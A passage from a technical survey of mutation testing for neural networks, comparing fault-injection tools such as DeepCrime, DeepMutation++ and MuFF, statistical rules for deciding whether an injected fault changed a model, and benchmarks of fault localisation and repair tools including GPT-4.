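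The tool converts the training program into a syntax tree, finds calls such as `compile` and `fit`, and changes their arguments or inserts calls to its own functions. To change the number of epochs, it only has to replace one number. It has to change layers just before `compile`, because the model's structure is fixed after that.

### Why mutants differ in usefulness

Humbatova and colleagues compared DeepCrime with DeepMutation++ on four systems, using each system's normal test set and a weaker version without the most revealing cases. A useful collection of mutants should give the weaker set a clearly lower mutation score. For the digits, the weaker set contained only the 4,813 images on which the network was completely confident. DeepCrime's score fell from 1.00 to 0.12 on this set, while DeepMutation++'s fell only from 0.059 to 0.051. DeepCrime was also more sensitive to the weakening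 of the test set on the other three systems.

However, the researchers calculated the two scores differently. For DeepMutation++, they averaged the share of mutants that each image kills by itself over all the images. Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues (2023) object in *TEASMA* that such an average may be a poor measure of what a whole test set can do, since the score is high only if many images each kill most of the mutants.

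Kim and colleagues later scored both tools in the same way, and most of the DeepMutation++ operators still did poorly. They measured sensitivity, the share of the mutation score lost when the weak test set replaces the strong one. On the digits, adding noise to weights had a sensitivity of 97%, but no other DeepMutation++ operator whose sensitivity they could calculate got much above 1%. They suspected that the other operators changed the network too drastically. Reversing the sign of a neuron's output, for example, may make the network so bad that any test set will kill the mutant.

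Their own tool, MuFF, makes gentler changes to the finished network. Its weight inhibitor picks a random share of the weights, 5% by default, and shrinks each one:

new weight = old weight × (1 − λ)

With λ = 0.3, a weight of 0.50 becomes 0.35. The weight stays the same at λ = 0, drops to zero at λ = 1, and never changes sign. A second operator, the neuron inhibitor, shrinks the outgoing weights of selected neurons in the same way. MuFF searches for the smallest λ that produces a detectable change, much as DeepCrime does with its percentages. It also applies each change to 20 separately trained copies of the network and discards mutants whose accuracy varies too much between copies.

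On the digits, both operators had a sensitivity of 100%, while DeepCrime's operators averaged 85%. Across four systems, MuFF's average was 25 percentage points higher than DeepCrime's and 60 points higher than DeepMutation++'s, although its lead over DeepCrime was under three points for a network that estimates where an eye is looking. Some of the perfect scores should be read with caution, because Kim and colleagues also recorded 100% when the search found usable mutants with the strong set but none with the weak set.

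These results weaken one argument for DeepCrime. Humbatova and colleagues had suggested that its mutants might be more sensitive because they imitate real faults, or because the change comes before training. MuFF's operators neither imitate real faults nor act before training, so a well-chosen size of change may explain much of the difference in sensitivity. The two kinds of mutant still differ, though. When Kim and colleagues compared neuron activity inside the mutants, MuFF's resembled one another more than they resembled DeepCrime's.

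### What retraining costs

MuFF takes an average of 339 seconds to make a mutant. DeepCrime takes 20,545 seconds, or nearly six hours, which is 61 times as long. The ratio ranges from 6 for the digit classifier, which trains quickly, to 132 for the eye-gaze network. DeepMutation++ takes 23 seconds per mutant because it doesn't search for a good setting or check whether the result is stable.

DeepCrime is slow mainly because it trains every mutant 20 times, to allow for chance differences between runs. Humbatova and colleagues tested 670 combinations of operator and settings in their original experiments, which took 13,400 training runs.

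Abbasishahkoo and colleagues report a larger ratio, but from a different comparison. Using one small digit-recognition network, they timed the whole analysis, which included making the mutants and running samples of images through them. It took less than 49 minutes with DeepMutation++ and more than 123 hours with DeepCrime, about 150 times as long. For this reason, they used after-training operators in the rest of their work.

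Neither ratio is likely to hold for much larger networks, because injecting faults before training takes longer when training itself takes longer. If a network takes a week to train, a single DeepCrime mutant would take 20 weeks on the same equipment. Researchers who work on large language models usually avoid this by training a finished model further to plant a behaviour.

### Is the training script really the program?

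DeepCrime's approach assumes that changing the training data or script is a fair equivalent of changing a line in an ordinary program. Panichella and Liem (2021), in *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?*, dispute this. They compare training to test-driven development, in which programmers write tests first and then revise the program until it passes them. The training data serve as the tests, since every image comes with the expected answer. The training algorithm corresponds to the programmer and revises the network until it passes enough of the tests, so the program is the trained network.

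If this comparison is right, mislabelling training images changes the tests, whereas mutation testing leaves the tests alone and changes the program. Panichella and Liem call changes to the training script ambiguous, because the script might be the program or only a specification for it. If it is a specification, replacing the loss function is more like writing a new program to a different specification than putting a bug into an existing one. Only injecting faults after training clearly changes the program, and even then some operators make changes that a training algorithm never would, such as duplicating a layer.

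DeepCrime's rationale is that developers choose the data and write the script, so their mistakes are there, and the taxonomy records those mistakes. This seems the better starting point for grading debugging tools, because a developer with a bad network needs to know what to change in the data or script, regardless of whether a theorist would call the script a program or a specification.

The objection also doesn't rule out using before-training mutants to grade test data. DeepCrime alters the training images but grades the separate test images, which it leaves unchanged. If results on the test images don't reveal the difference between a network trained on bad labels and one trained on good labels, that is useful for the developer to know.

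Panichella and Liem make a stronger argument about the competent programmer hypothesis and the coupling effect. They point out that nobody has settled what counts as a small mutant of a neural network, or how to tell whether a network is close to correct. A developer therefore can't assume that either idea carries over from ordinary programs.

They also doubt that the existing data operators imitate the mistakes that matter most. A biased choice of training examples can lead to discriminatory decisions even though no single example looks wrong. DeepCrime partly addresses this with an operator that finds the classes with fewer examples than average and removes more examples from them. But this operator selects examples by label, so it could not produce a case like the hospital stamp on the X-rays, where every label may be correct and the problem comes from something else in the images.

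### Reinforcement learning and ordinary code mutants

muPRL (2025) takes an approach like DeepCrime's to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Its operators also come from real faults. Such systems have settings that an image classifier lacks, such as how often to try something new, so they need operators of their own.

In *How Do Injected Bugs Affect Deep Learning?*, Jia, Zhong and colleagues applied an ordinary mutation tool to three versions of a program that learns to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and to the libraries these versions use (Theano, TensorFlow and Keras). The tool made changes such as replacing `+` with `-` or adding 1 to a number, and produced 1,832 buggy variants. About 40% crashed, and four hung. The other 60% finished training without any visible error, and most of those were not significantly different in accuracy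 from the clean version.

Fewer ordinary code mutants crashed or trained obviously bad networks than DeepMutation had expected. Many of the silent mutants would not count as faults under the definition that requires poor performance, but they could still do harm that average accuracy doesn't reveal. Jia and colleagues may also have missed small effects because they ran each buggy version only once.

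Studies of real bugs suffer from a survival bias. Developers rarely detect a bug that leaves accuracy almost unchanged, so such bugs seldom get reported. The same bias probably affects DeepCrime's operators, since they come from faults that people noticed and discussed. A debugging tool could do well on all of them and still miss bugs that barely change accuracy.

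## Deciding whether an injected fault has changed the model

Anyone who injects a fault into a network has to check that the fault changed the model. Training is partly random, so a mutant may differ from the original for reasons unrelated to the fault.

### Why one wrong answer proves nothing

In *A Probabilistic Framework for Mutation Testing in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Tambon, Khomh and Antoniol trained the digit classifier 200 times without injecting any fault. On average, the networks classified 99.15% of the 10,000 test images correctly, so each made about 85 errors, but not all on the same images. If two of them had 50 errors in common, each would misclassify about 35 images that the other got right. A researcher who believed that one of the two was a mutant could mistake those 35 errors for evidence of an injected fault.

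Under the basic rule in *DeepMutation*, a test set kills a mutant if the mutant misclassifies even one image that the original model classifies correctly. *DeepMutation* found that a large test set killed mutants too easily under this rule, so it instead counts the classes in which each mutant makes such errors. If five mutants of a classifier for the ten digits misclassify images from 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 of the digits respectively, the mutation score is 25 out of a possible 50, or 0.5. The paper also excludes mutants with very high error rates. Neither change allows for chance. The 35 images above would probably include most of the ten digits, so a network with no fault would get a high score.

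The rule did even worse on a network that steers a car from camera images. Jahangirova and Tonella (2019), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Mutation Operators for Deep Learning Systems*, counted a mutant as killed if its steering angle was too far off for at least one image. They tried three limits, and every mutant exceeded all three on at least one image in every run, so all of them were counted as killed.

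A fixed limit on the drop in overall accuracy is less sensitive to single images, but the verdict can still change from run to run. When Jahangirova and Tonella reversed the outputs of 5% of a digit network's neurons, accuracy fell by more than five percentage points in 36% of the runs. Fixed limits can also miss large faults. When the same researchers deleted training images of the digit zero, a one-point limit did not detect the fault until 99% of the zeros were gone, and even then it missed the fault in 4 of 25 runs. A ten-point limit missed it even with every zero deleted, because zeros are only about a tenth of the images.

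### A statistical rule

Jahangirova and Tonella proposed comparing groups of networks instead:

1. Split the data into training and test images in several different ways, and train the original network on each split.
2. Apply the mutation operator each time, retraining if the fault goes in before training.
3. Measure the accuracy of every network on its test images.
4. Calculate the p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the fault had no effect. It must be below 0.05.
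5. Calculate Cohen's d, which is the difference between the two average accuracies divided by their standard deviation (a measure of how much accuracy varies between trainings). It must be at least 0.2.

The test set kills the mutant only if it meets both conditions. Jahangirova and Tonella ran training 20 times for each setting, or 25 times if the operator picked training data at random.

Suppose the original averages 98.0% and the mutant 97.8%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points in both groups. Cohen's d is 0.2 ÷ 0.3, or about 0.67, which is well above the minimum. Whether the difference is significant depends on how many networks the researcher trained. The p-values below come from a standard t-test. The last column gives the statistical power, the chance of a significant result if the true difference is this large.

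| Trainings of each | p-value | Verdict | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.15 | Survives | 30% |
| 20 | 0.04 | Killed | 54% |
| 40 | 0.004 | Killed | 84% |
| 60 | 0.0004 | Killed | 95% |

The averages and the spread are the same in every row, so the verdict depends on how many networks were trained. A mutant may survive because the fault has no effect, or because the researcher trained too few networks to detect one. Jahangirova and Tonella guard against the second possibility by requiring statistical power above 95%, which would take about 60 trainings of each network in this example. Humbatova and colleagues required only 80% for DeepCrime, and still had to exclude eight of its operators when they scored test sets for the digit classifier.

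The minimum effect size is needed because even a tiny difference becomes significant with enough trainings. With 1,000 trainings of each network, averages of 98.00% and 97.97% would give a p-value of about 0.03, but d would be only 0.1, so the mutant would survive. DeepCrime raises the minimum from 0.2 to 0.5. This makes no difference at 20 trainings, because a gap already needs a d of about 0.6 to be significant. The 0.5 minimum starts to matter at a little over 30 trainings, and the 0.2 minimum at nearly 200.

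A large d does not mean users would notice the fault. Among the 200 clean digit classifiers, accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.06 points. With so little variation, a drop of 0.03 points, or three images in 10,000, gives a d of 0.5.

The rule separates strong test sets from weak ones fairly well. On the digits, images that were difficult for the original network killed 70% of the mutants, while the same number of easy images killed 33%. Larger test sets also scored higher than smaller ones for three of the four networks that Jahangirova and Tonella compared. For the fourth, a 5% sample of the test images scored 65% and a 50% sample scored 57%, although they write that the larger sample always did better.

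### Verdicts that change with the sample

Tambon and colleagues tested how often DeepCrime's rule gives the same result when repeated. In addition to their 200 clean digit classifiers, they trained 200 mutants for each of five amounts of deleted training data. They then repeatedly drew 20 clean networks and 20 mutants at random and applied the rule to each sample. As a control, they compared clean networks with other clean networks.

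| Training data deleted | Comparisons in which the rule found a mutant |
|---|---|
| None | 6% |
| 3.12% | 13% |
| 9.29% | 45% |
| 12.38% | 47% |
| 18.57% | 85% |
| 30.93% | 100% |

The 6% for clean networks is about what one would expect, since a p-value threshold of 0.05 allows a false alarm roughly one time in twenty. The middle of the table is more worrying, because two researchers could inject the same fault, use the same test images and still disagree about whether it had any effect. When Tambon and colleagues applied the rule to the networks that DeepCrime's developers had published, it killed the mutant with 9.29% of the data deleted but not the one with 12.38% deleted.

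Injecting faults after training has the same problem. Kim and colleagues report that mutants made this way are often unstable, both when the original network is retrained and when the same operator is applied again.

Tambon and colleagues propose reporting the probability that the rule kills a mutant. Their method draws 100 random samples from the trained networks and counts how many lead to a kill. It starts by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then updates this with the count, so 80 kills out of 100 give an estimate of about 0.79, with a range of uncertainty. Because the number of trained networks is limited, the method repeats the calculation on 100 resampled versions of the collection and averages the results into a curve showing how plausible each probability is.

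To turn the curve into a verdict, they measure how far it is from two ideal curves, one for a mutant that the rule never kills and one for a mutant that it always kills:

similarity ratio = distance from "never killed" ÷ distance from "always killed"

A ratio of 1 supports neither verdict, and a higher ratio supports a kill. They suggest 1.15 as a cautious minimum for a kill. Of the five deletions in the table, only the largest reaches it. They also looked at five replacements for an activation function in the digit classifier. DeepCrime's rule killed all five mutants, but only two had a high ratio. The other three had ratios of about 1.

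This makes verdicts more repeatable, but they still depend on the sample size. The method estimates how often a test on 20 networks of each kind would kill the mutant. If that happens 45% of the time, Cohen's d is probably about 0.6, and one ordinary test on all 200 networks of each kind would almost certainly kill the mutant. But the method gives the same mutant a ratio of 1.00, which by default means survival. The ratio also changes little over a wide middle range. Deleting 18.57% of the data produces a mutant that is killed about four times in five, yet its ratio is only 1.05.

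The method is also slow. Tambon and colleagues found that the remaining error was fairly small with about 190 trainings, though fewer may be enough for some faults. DeepCrime's 20 trainings take nearly six hours per mutant on average, so 190 would take more than two days.

### The killing probability of a single input

Average accuracy says nothing about which images reveal a fault. To find out, Humbatova and colleagues pair each trained copy of the original with a trained copy of the mutant and calculate a killing probability for every input:

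killing probability = pairs in which the original is right and the mutant wrong ÷ all pairs

If this happens for an image in 6 of 20 pairs, its estimated killing probability is 0.3. Humbatova and colleagues put a 90% confidence interval around the estimate, here from 0.16 to 0.48. With 2 of 5 pairs, the interval would run from 0.14 to 0.73. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* used five pairs when it compared mutants with natural faults, so its figures for single images are rough, although it adds them up over whole test sets.

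An image can have a killing probability above zero even if the "mutant" has no fault. Suppose clean networks classify a smudged digit correctly half the time. If two clean networks are chosen at random, the first will be right and the second wrong a quarter of the time, which gives the image a killing probability of 0.25. The definition does not subtract this baseline, so ambiguous images can seem better at revealing faults than they are.

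### Choosing which faults to keep

Researchers usually discard mutants that no available test set can kill, because they may be equivalent to the original. Of the 20 operators that Jahangirova and Tonella tested, three never produced a mutant that their largest test set could kill: shuffling the training data, duplicating some of it, and changing biases (constants that neurons add to their inputs). They also applied an ordinary Python mutation tool to the training programs, and their rule killed only 50 of the 145 mutants that trained normally.

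They also discarded mutants so bad that even their weakest test sets killed them. The useful range between these extremes varies widely across operators and networks. Most operators that alter training data had no detectable effect until they altered at least 25% of it. But in two networks that classify small colour photographs, shuffling the incoming weights of 0.5% of the neurons produced a mutant that any test set could kill. *DeepMutation*'s fixed setting of 1% would therefore be too weak for many operators and too strong for others.

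Studies can disagree about the range even for one operator. Jahangirova and Tonella had to mislabel 50% of the images of zeros before their rule detected a change, whereas DeepCrime's search found a change with only about 3% of one digit's images mislabeled. Some of this difference probably comes from the setup. Jahangirova and Tonella split the data differently for different training runs, which adds variation that can hide a small effect. For DeepCrime, Humbatova and colleagues measured the effect on the training images, to which they expected the network to be most sensitive.

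DeepCrime also uses the training images as the standard for its mutation score. Suppose the training images can kill every mutant with more than 5% of the data deleted, but the test images can kill only those with more than 25% deleted. The maximum deletion is 99%, so the test images cover 74 of the 94 percentage points that the training images cover, and the score is 74/94, or 0.79. The score excludes any mutant that the training images can't kill.

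Humbatova and colleagues call a mutant trivial if the killing probability averages at least 0.9 over the training images. Only 13 of their 280 killable mutants were trivial, and 12 of those had a changed loss function. But the threshold is too high for some networks. A broken digit classifier that answers "1" to everything is right about a tenth of the time, so its average would be just under 0.9. For a network that tells five speakers apart, mutants with a changed loss function averaged 0.794, about what guessing would produce, yet none counted as trivial.

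They also looked for redundant mutants, which are killed by the same inputs that kill some harder mutant. About half of the digit classifier's killable mutants were redundant, often because the tool used an extreme setting, such as deleting 99% of the training data. For the steering network, 37 of 40 were redundant, mainly because one mutant was so hard to kill that it made almost all the others redundant. Without that mutant, only seven were redundant.

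To avoid extreme settings, DeepCrime searches for the weakest fault that its rule can still kill, but the rule's verdict is least reliable around that strength. In Tambon and colleagues' experiment, when 12.38% of the data was deleted, the rule killed the mutant in 47% of comparisons. The search tries 6.19% next if the rule kills that mutant and 18.57% if it doesn't, so two people who run the same search could put faults of quite different strength into their benchmarks.

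Filtering of this kind makes a benchmark harder for test sets, since the remaining faults have small but detectable effects. It is less clear how filtering changes the difficulty for debugging tools. A network that learns nothing is trivial to detect, but the cause may be hard to find, and a filter for trivial mutants would remove it. Filtering also removes faults that affect only a few inputs. If a fault made the digit classifier misread an unusual style of 7 that appears twice in 10,000 test images, accuracy would fall by 0.02 percentage points. This gives a d of about 0.33, which is below DeepCrime's minimum however many networks someone trains. Researchers who plant a behaviour in a language model avoid this problem by checking for the behaviour itself.

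### When accuracy cannot show the fault

All of these rules can fail if the task is too easy. If every copy of the original and of the mutant scores 100%, accuracy does not vary, and Cohen's d becomes zero divided by zero. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* reports this problem for several of its 86 natural faults, and its mutation tools often stopped early as a result.

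An injected fault can sometimes change a network's loss without changing its accuracy. Accuracy depends only on whether the network's top answer is right, while the loss depends on how much probability the network gives the right answer. With cross-entropy loss, a network that gives the right digit a probability of 0.99 has a loss of about 0.01 on that image, and one that gives it 0.60 has a loss of about 0.51, although both classify the image correctly.

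For one fault from the DeepFD collection, accuracy stayed at 100% and only the loss differed. Two faults from defect4ML also showed up mainly in the loss. After switching to loss as the criterion for these two, the researchers could generate mutants, which behaved very much like the natural faults.

For other faults, the loss didn't help. One program from the DeepLocalize collection had such unbalanced classes that the faulty, corrected and mutated networks all had the same accuracy and loss. In another DeepFD case, the faulty and corrected networks were both perfectly accurate, and the comparison with mutants gave zero on every measure.

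In some programs, the natural fault showed up in the accuracy but the injected faults generally didn't. One program had only 20 training examples, and all of its before-training mutants reached 100% accuracy, while the network with the natural fault scored about 60%. Three other programs shared an artificial dataset whose classes were very easy to separate. Their natural faults also lowered accuracy, but nearly all the mutants learned the task perfectly.

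Under the definition that requires insufficient performance, it is debatable whether a change that affects only the loss is a fault. If the network classifies every test image correctly, it may be good enough for its task. But the test images may be too easy, and lower confidence on them could be a sign that the network will fail on harder ones.

The study recommends checking for such problems before injecting faults. The network's accuracy should be below 100%, its loss should vary between training runs, and the test data should be neither trivial nor badly unbalanced. The study also recommends combining several criteria, such as accuracy, loss, confidence and results for each class. This would catch more faults but also raise more false alarms. With four independent tests at the usual 0.05 threshold, a network with no fault would fail at least one about 19% of the time, so each test would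 need a stricter threshold.

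## Scoring tools that locate and repair training faults

A developer whose network has poor accuracy wants to know what to change in the training script. A localisation tool might identify the loss function as faulty, while a repair tool proposes new settings. Researchers score both kinds of tool on injected faults and on natural faults with a known fix.

*DeepFD* (Cao, Wen and colleagues, 2022) takes an example from the programming forum Stack Overflow. A user's tiny network for computing XOR (1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1) was stuck at about 50% accuracy. The learning rate and loss function were unsuitable, and the network needed more training epochs. Cao and colleagues ran four tools on this program and got four different answers.

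### Rules, classifiers and mutants

The oldest of these tools apply fixed rules to signals from the training process. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning* (Humbatova, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes two of them. DeepLocalize records the loss, the weights, the neurons' outputs and the gradients (the values the optimiser uses to adjust each weight). It checks these records against a list of known symptoms and reports the layer and the stage of training where one appears. Its successor, DeepDiagnosis, checks for more symptoms and suggests changes.

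AutoTrainer looks for five symptoms, such as gradients that shrink almost to nothing or a loss that swings up and down. For each symptom, it has an ordered list of remedies. It applies one, continues training for another epoch, and tries the next if the symptom persists. UMLAUT monitors training and also checks the program itself, using ten rules of thumb from sources such as textbooks, courses and blogs. Its evaluation was mainly a user study in which 15 participants debugged programs with injected bugs.

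On the XOR program, AutoTrainer found nothing because none of the symptoms it checks for appeared. DeepLocalize stopped after one epoch and reported a numerical error in the last layer, which was not one of the three faults. UMLAUT correctly warned about the learning rate, but it also raised two "critical" alarms because the last layer did not use softmax, a function that turns a layer's outputs into probabilities adding up to 1. The XOR network has only one output, so adding softmax would have set it to 1 for every input and made the network useless.

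DeepFD learns its rules from injected faults. Cao and colleagues seeded hundreds of working programs with five types of fault: a poor loss function, optimiser, learning rate or activation function, or too few epochs. They kept the programs that became measurably worse, which gave them thousands of examples. DeepFD records 20 quantities while a network trains, such as the loss and how often it rises, and summarises each with eight statistics. Three standard classifiers then learn which patterns in these 160 numbers go with which fault. For a new program, DeepFD reports every type of fault that any classifier predicts and finds the lines that set the relevant values. It named all three faults in the XOR program, plus the activation functions, which were not among them.

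Deep4Deep takes the same approach with a larger classifier, a recurrent network that processes the training signals epoch by epoch. Wardat, Le and Dantas Cruz (2023), in *An Effective Data-Driven Approach for Localizing Deep Learning Faults*, trained it on mutants that they made with DeepCrime.

deepmufl uses mutants in another way. Ghanbari, Thomas and colleagues (2023), in *Mutation-based Fault Localization of Deep Neural Networks*, adapted Metallaxis and MUSE, the two mutation-based techniques for ordinary software, to finished networks. Their tool sorts the test inputs into those that the network gets right (passing) and those that it gets wrong (failing). It then applies 79 mutation operators to the network's layers, without retraining, and records which outputs change. By default, it scores each mutant like this:

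suspicion = failing inputs whose output changes ÷ all inputs whose output changes

A layer's score is the highest among its mutants. In Ghanbari and colleagues' example, a two-layer network predicts whether three lengths form a triangle and gets two of six test inputs right. Halving the weights of one neuron in the second layer changes the output for two failing inputs and one passing input, which gives a score of 2/3. Replacing that layer's `relu` with `softmax` changes the output for three failing inputs and no passing ones, which gives a score of 1. Mutants of the first layer affect only passing inputs and score 0. deepmufl therefore ranks the second layer first, and replacing its `relu` with `softmax` in the script raises accuracy from 33% to 67%.

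On 109 bugs from Stack Overflow, deepmufl ranked the faulty layer first in 53 cases, compared with 30 for DeepDiagnosis. It did so with the MUSE formula, which came last when Pearson and colleagues compared techniques on ordinary software. The type of bug may explain the difference. Ghanbari and colleagues used only faults in the model itself, such as wrong activation functions and missing layers, and a single mutation can undo a wrong activation function. deepmufl can't find a poor learning rate, because a finished network has no learning rate to mutate. Ranking the right layer first is also fairly easy in a small network. In the two-layer triangle example, a random guess would be right half the time.

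### Thirteen injected faults and nine natural ones

Humbatova and colleagues compared four tools on 13 injected faults and nine natural ones. The injected faults are DeepCrime mutants of three networks, which classify handwritten digits (MNIST), small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) and Reuters news stories. None of the mutants has faulty training data. The natural faults are the nine of the 58 in the DeepFD collection that passed a reproducibility check.

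They left out AutoTrainer, whose purpose is to patch a trained model, and DeepLocalize, whose messages do not translate into types of fault. The four tools were DeepFD, DeepDiagnosis, UMLAUT and Neuralint, which checks a program against 23 rules without training anything. Each tool received two scores:

recall = correctly named fault types ÷ fault types on record

precision = correctly named fault types ÷ all fault types named

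In one natural case with four recorded faults, DeepFD named three fault types and got two right, so its recall was 2/4 and its precision 2/3. The table gives the averages.

| Tool | Recall, injected | Recall, natural | Precision, injected | Precision, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFD | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| Neuralint | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| UMLAUT | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
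| DeepDiagnosis | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.11 |

Three of the tools tie on the injected faults, with 4 out of 13 each. DeepFD's large lead on the natural faults comes entirely from two of the nine networks, for which it named every fault. Without those two networks, DeepFD, Neuralint and UMLAUT would all have an average recall of about 0.10. A rough 95% confidence interval for DeepFD's average recall of 0.30 across all nine runs from 0 to 0.63. The nine faults also favour DeepFD, as Humbatova and colleagues acknowledge, because its designers chose its five fault types by looking at the collection these faults come from.

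DeepFD's scores look even worse when compared with random guessing. It named about three of its five fault types for each injected fault. Picking the same number of types at random would give an expected recall of about 0.42 on the injected faults and 0.29 on the natural ones, while DeepFD scored 0.31 and 0.30. The study doesn't include a random baseline for localisation.

The other three tools scored much lower on natural faults than on injected ones. This may not mean that injected faults are easier to find, because a mutant has one fault and the natural cases average 2.7, so one correct answer earns less credit on a natural case. UMLAUT named at least one fault correctly in 4 of the 13 mutants and 1 of the 9 natural cases, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

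The mix of faults also affects the scores. Three of Neuralint's four successes on mutants involved badly chosen starting weights, a fault that none of the nine natural cases has. In one of the three, Neuralint reported the wrong layer and still got credit. DeepFD never reports a layer. If its two correct answers about activation functions count as misses for that reason, its recall over all 22 cases drops from 0.31 to 0.21.

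UMLAUT suggested using softmax in the last layer for 20 of the 22 networks, and DeepDiagnosis did so for 15. In about 70% of these cases, the layer already used softmax. Humbatova and colleagues removed those suggestions before calculating precision, which also helped both tools' scores. A developer using the tools would still see the suggestions and have to work out which ones to ignore.

Three of the four tools had better results in their developers' tests. Humbatova and colleagues report that DeepDiagnosis had correctly identified 87% of the faulty models in one collection and 68% in another, Neuralint had detected 71% of the faults in 34 programs, and DeepFD had located 42% of the faults in its collection. Some of the difference comes from scoring, since detecting that a model is faulty is easier than naming every fault in it. The choice of faults probably also matters, since DeepDiagnosis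 found only 28% in Ghanbari and colleagues' test.

### When several repairs work

If somebody injects a fault by making the learning rate ten times too small, the obvious repair is to restore the old value, but training for many more epochs or switching to an optimiser that adapts its own step size might also work. A tool that suggests either alternative gets no credit if the benchmark accepts only the original setting. Natural faults have the same problem, since the recorded fix is what somebody on Stack Overflow suggested and may be only partial.

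To find other repairs, Humbatova and colleagues borrowed an idea from research on ordinary programs, where a mutation is neutral if it leaves the program's behaviour on its tests unchanged. Their neutrality analysis searches outwards from the faulty network:

1. Train the faulty network ten times and average its accuracy.
2. Make every variant that differs from it in one setting. For example, swap the optimiser, multiply the learning rate by ten, halve the number of epochs or delete a layer.
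3. Train each variant ten times, and keep those that are at least as accurate on average as the network they came from.
4. Record as an alternative repair any variant that is at least as accurate as the known repair.
5. Repeat the process from the five best variants, and continue until no variants remain or 48 hours have passed.

The search found an average of 69 alternative repairs for each injected fault and 28 for each natural one. It found none for four of the 22 cases and 291 for one of the digit classifiers. These numbers depend partly on how quickly each network trains, because the search can try more variants of a fast one in 48 hours. It found at least 170 alternatives for each digit classifier and between 1 and 36 for each photograph classifier.

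Humbatova and colleagues then scored each tool against whichever accepted repair gave it the highest recall.

| Tool | Injected, original repair only | Injected, alternatives accepted | Natural, original repair only | Natural, alternatives accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFD | 0.31 | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Neuralint | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| UMLAUT | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| DeepDiagnosis | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

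In one CIFAR-10 mutant, the injected fault was in the starting weights. DeepFD instead reported faults in the optimiser, the activation function, the loss function and the number of epochs, so it originally scored 0. But changing one of these four also restores the accuracy, and counting that one as correct raises DeepFD's recall to 1, with a precision of 0.25.

Accepting alternative repairs is fairer to a tool that gives good but unexpected advice, although it also rewards long lists of faults. With dozens of acceptable repairs, a tool that names three or four types of fault will often match one by luck, and DeepFD, which names the most types, gained the most. Scoring random lists of the same length against the same repairs would show how much of the gain is luck.

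Some of the alternatives are also hard to call repairs, because a network with most of its settings changed is closer to a new design. For natural faults, the alternatives differ from the known repair in an average of 6.3 settings, and for one network the average is nearly 9 out of 13. Any change that restores accuracy is enough for a developer who only needs a working network, but one who plans to reuse the script on other data needs to know which setting was wrong. A change that only compensates for that setting may not help on the new data.

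### Language models as localisers and repairers

*DeepFD*'s classifiers need thousands of examples, but a large language model has already been trained on a great deal of code, including code for training neural networks. *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* extends the same comparison to OpenAI's GPT-4. The researchers gave it the program, the task, the name of the dataset if it was well known, and a general hint that the design or the settings might be wrong. GPT-4 listed an average of 6.5 possible faults per program, in ordinary English. One of the researchers assigned these answers to fault types and may have interpreted some of them generously.

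GPT-4 named the injected fault in all 13 mutants in all ten repetitions. On the natural faults, its average recall was 0.62, or 0.79 with alternative repairs accepted. Its precision was 0.36 on injected faults and 0.42 on natural ones, so most of its suggestions were wrong. Guessing can't explain these results, though, because it usually named only one to five of the 16 listed fault types for each mutant.

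The perfect score on mutants may partly reflect memory. MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Reuters are standard teaching datasets, and many working scripts for them are online. A model familiar with these scripts can spot the one odd setting without understanding why the network fails. This explanation remains possible even though, as the study points out, the injected faults could not have been in GPT-4's training data.

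To measure repair, the study uses an improvement rate:

improvement rate = (accuracy after repair − faulty accuracy) ÷ (accuracy with known repair − faulty accuracy)

For example, one Reuters mutant had an accuracy of 67%, compared with 82% for the original. A repair that brings it to 70% recovers 3 of the 15 lost percentage points, a rate of 0.2. The researchers tested 21 mutants and the nine natural faults. They compared three GPT models with AutoTrainer, with two programs that search systematically for good settings (HEBO and BOHB), and with random search, which tries settings at random. The search methods could run for 20 times as long as the faulty network took to train.

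| Method | Median improvement rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo | 1.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.95 |
| Random search | 0.55 |
| HEBO | 0.55 |
| BOHB | 0.45 |
| AutoTrainer | 0.18 |

AutoTrainer's result differs greatly from its developers' own. *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* (2024) reports that in the developers' evaluation, the tool found 316 faults in 262 programs and fixed 309. AutoTrainer stops when a symptom disappears, which doesn't guarantee that the network has become accurate. It lowered the accuracy of three of the seven Reuters mutants, in one case from 28% to 12%.

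The GPT models' results on mutants are less informative than they seem. GPT-4 brought all seven Reuters mutants to 81%, whether they started at 28% or at 67%. All three CIFAR-10 mutants ended at 68%, all three digit classifiers ended at 99%, and the eight mutants of the eye-gaze network also ended with identical scores. The repair prompt asked for a complete set of settings and gave no information about the fault. When the researchers tried pointing out the faulty settings, the answers barely changed. GPT-4 seems to have recommended good settings for each task without diagnosing anything, so its 21 successes on mutants amount to about four separate results. Its settings for the eye-gaze network were better than the original ones, so recalling the original script could not explain that result.

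This is still useful to a developer with a common task, who may not care about the diagnosis. But it worked less well on the natural faults. GPT-4 matched or beat random search on six of the nine. In one of the other three, random search raised accuracy from 28% to 57%, while GPT-4 reached 34%. In another, the known repair gives 99%, but neither method got above 13%. That network's faults included badly prepared input data, which no choice of model settings would correct.

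All three GPT models are now several generations old, and newer ones may well do better on natural faults. But the newer models' scores on this benchmark would be harder to interpret, because its answers, like the fixes in Defects4J, are now public and may be in their training data.

### Training and testing on the same injected faults

A tool that learns from mutants raises another problem, because its developers often test it on mutants too. Wardat and colleagues collected 30 popular working models from Kaggle, a site where people share data and code, and applied ten DeepCrime operators to them. They made 745 mutants with one fault and, by combining faults of different types, 8,344 with several. They picked 3,900 of these at random and used 70% to train Deep4Deep, 15% to tune it and 15% to test it. They also tested it on 44 natural cases from Stack Overflow and GitHub.

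| Test of Deep4Deep | Result |
|---|---|
| Mutants, accuracy | 94% |
| Mutants, recall | 79% |
| Natural cases recognised as faulty | 44 of 44 |
| Natural cases diagnosed | 24 of 44 (55%) |
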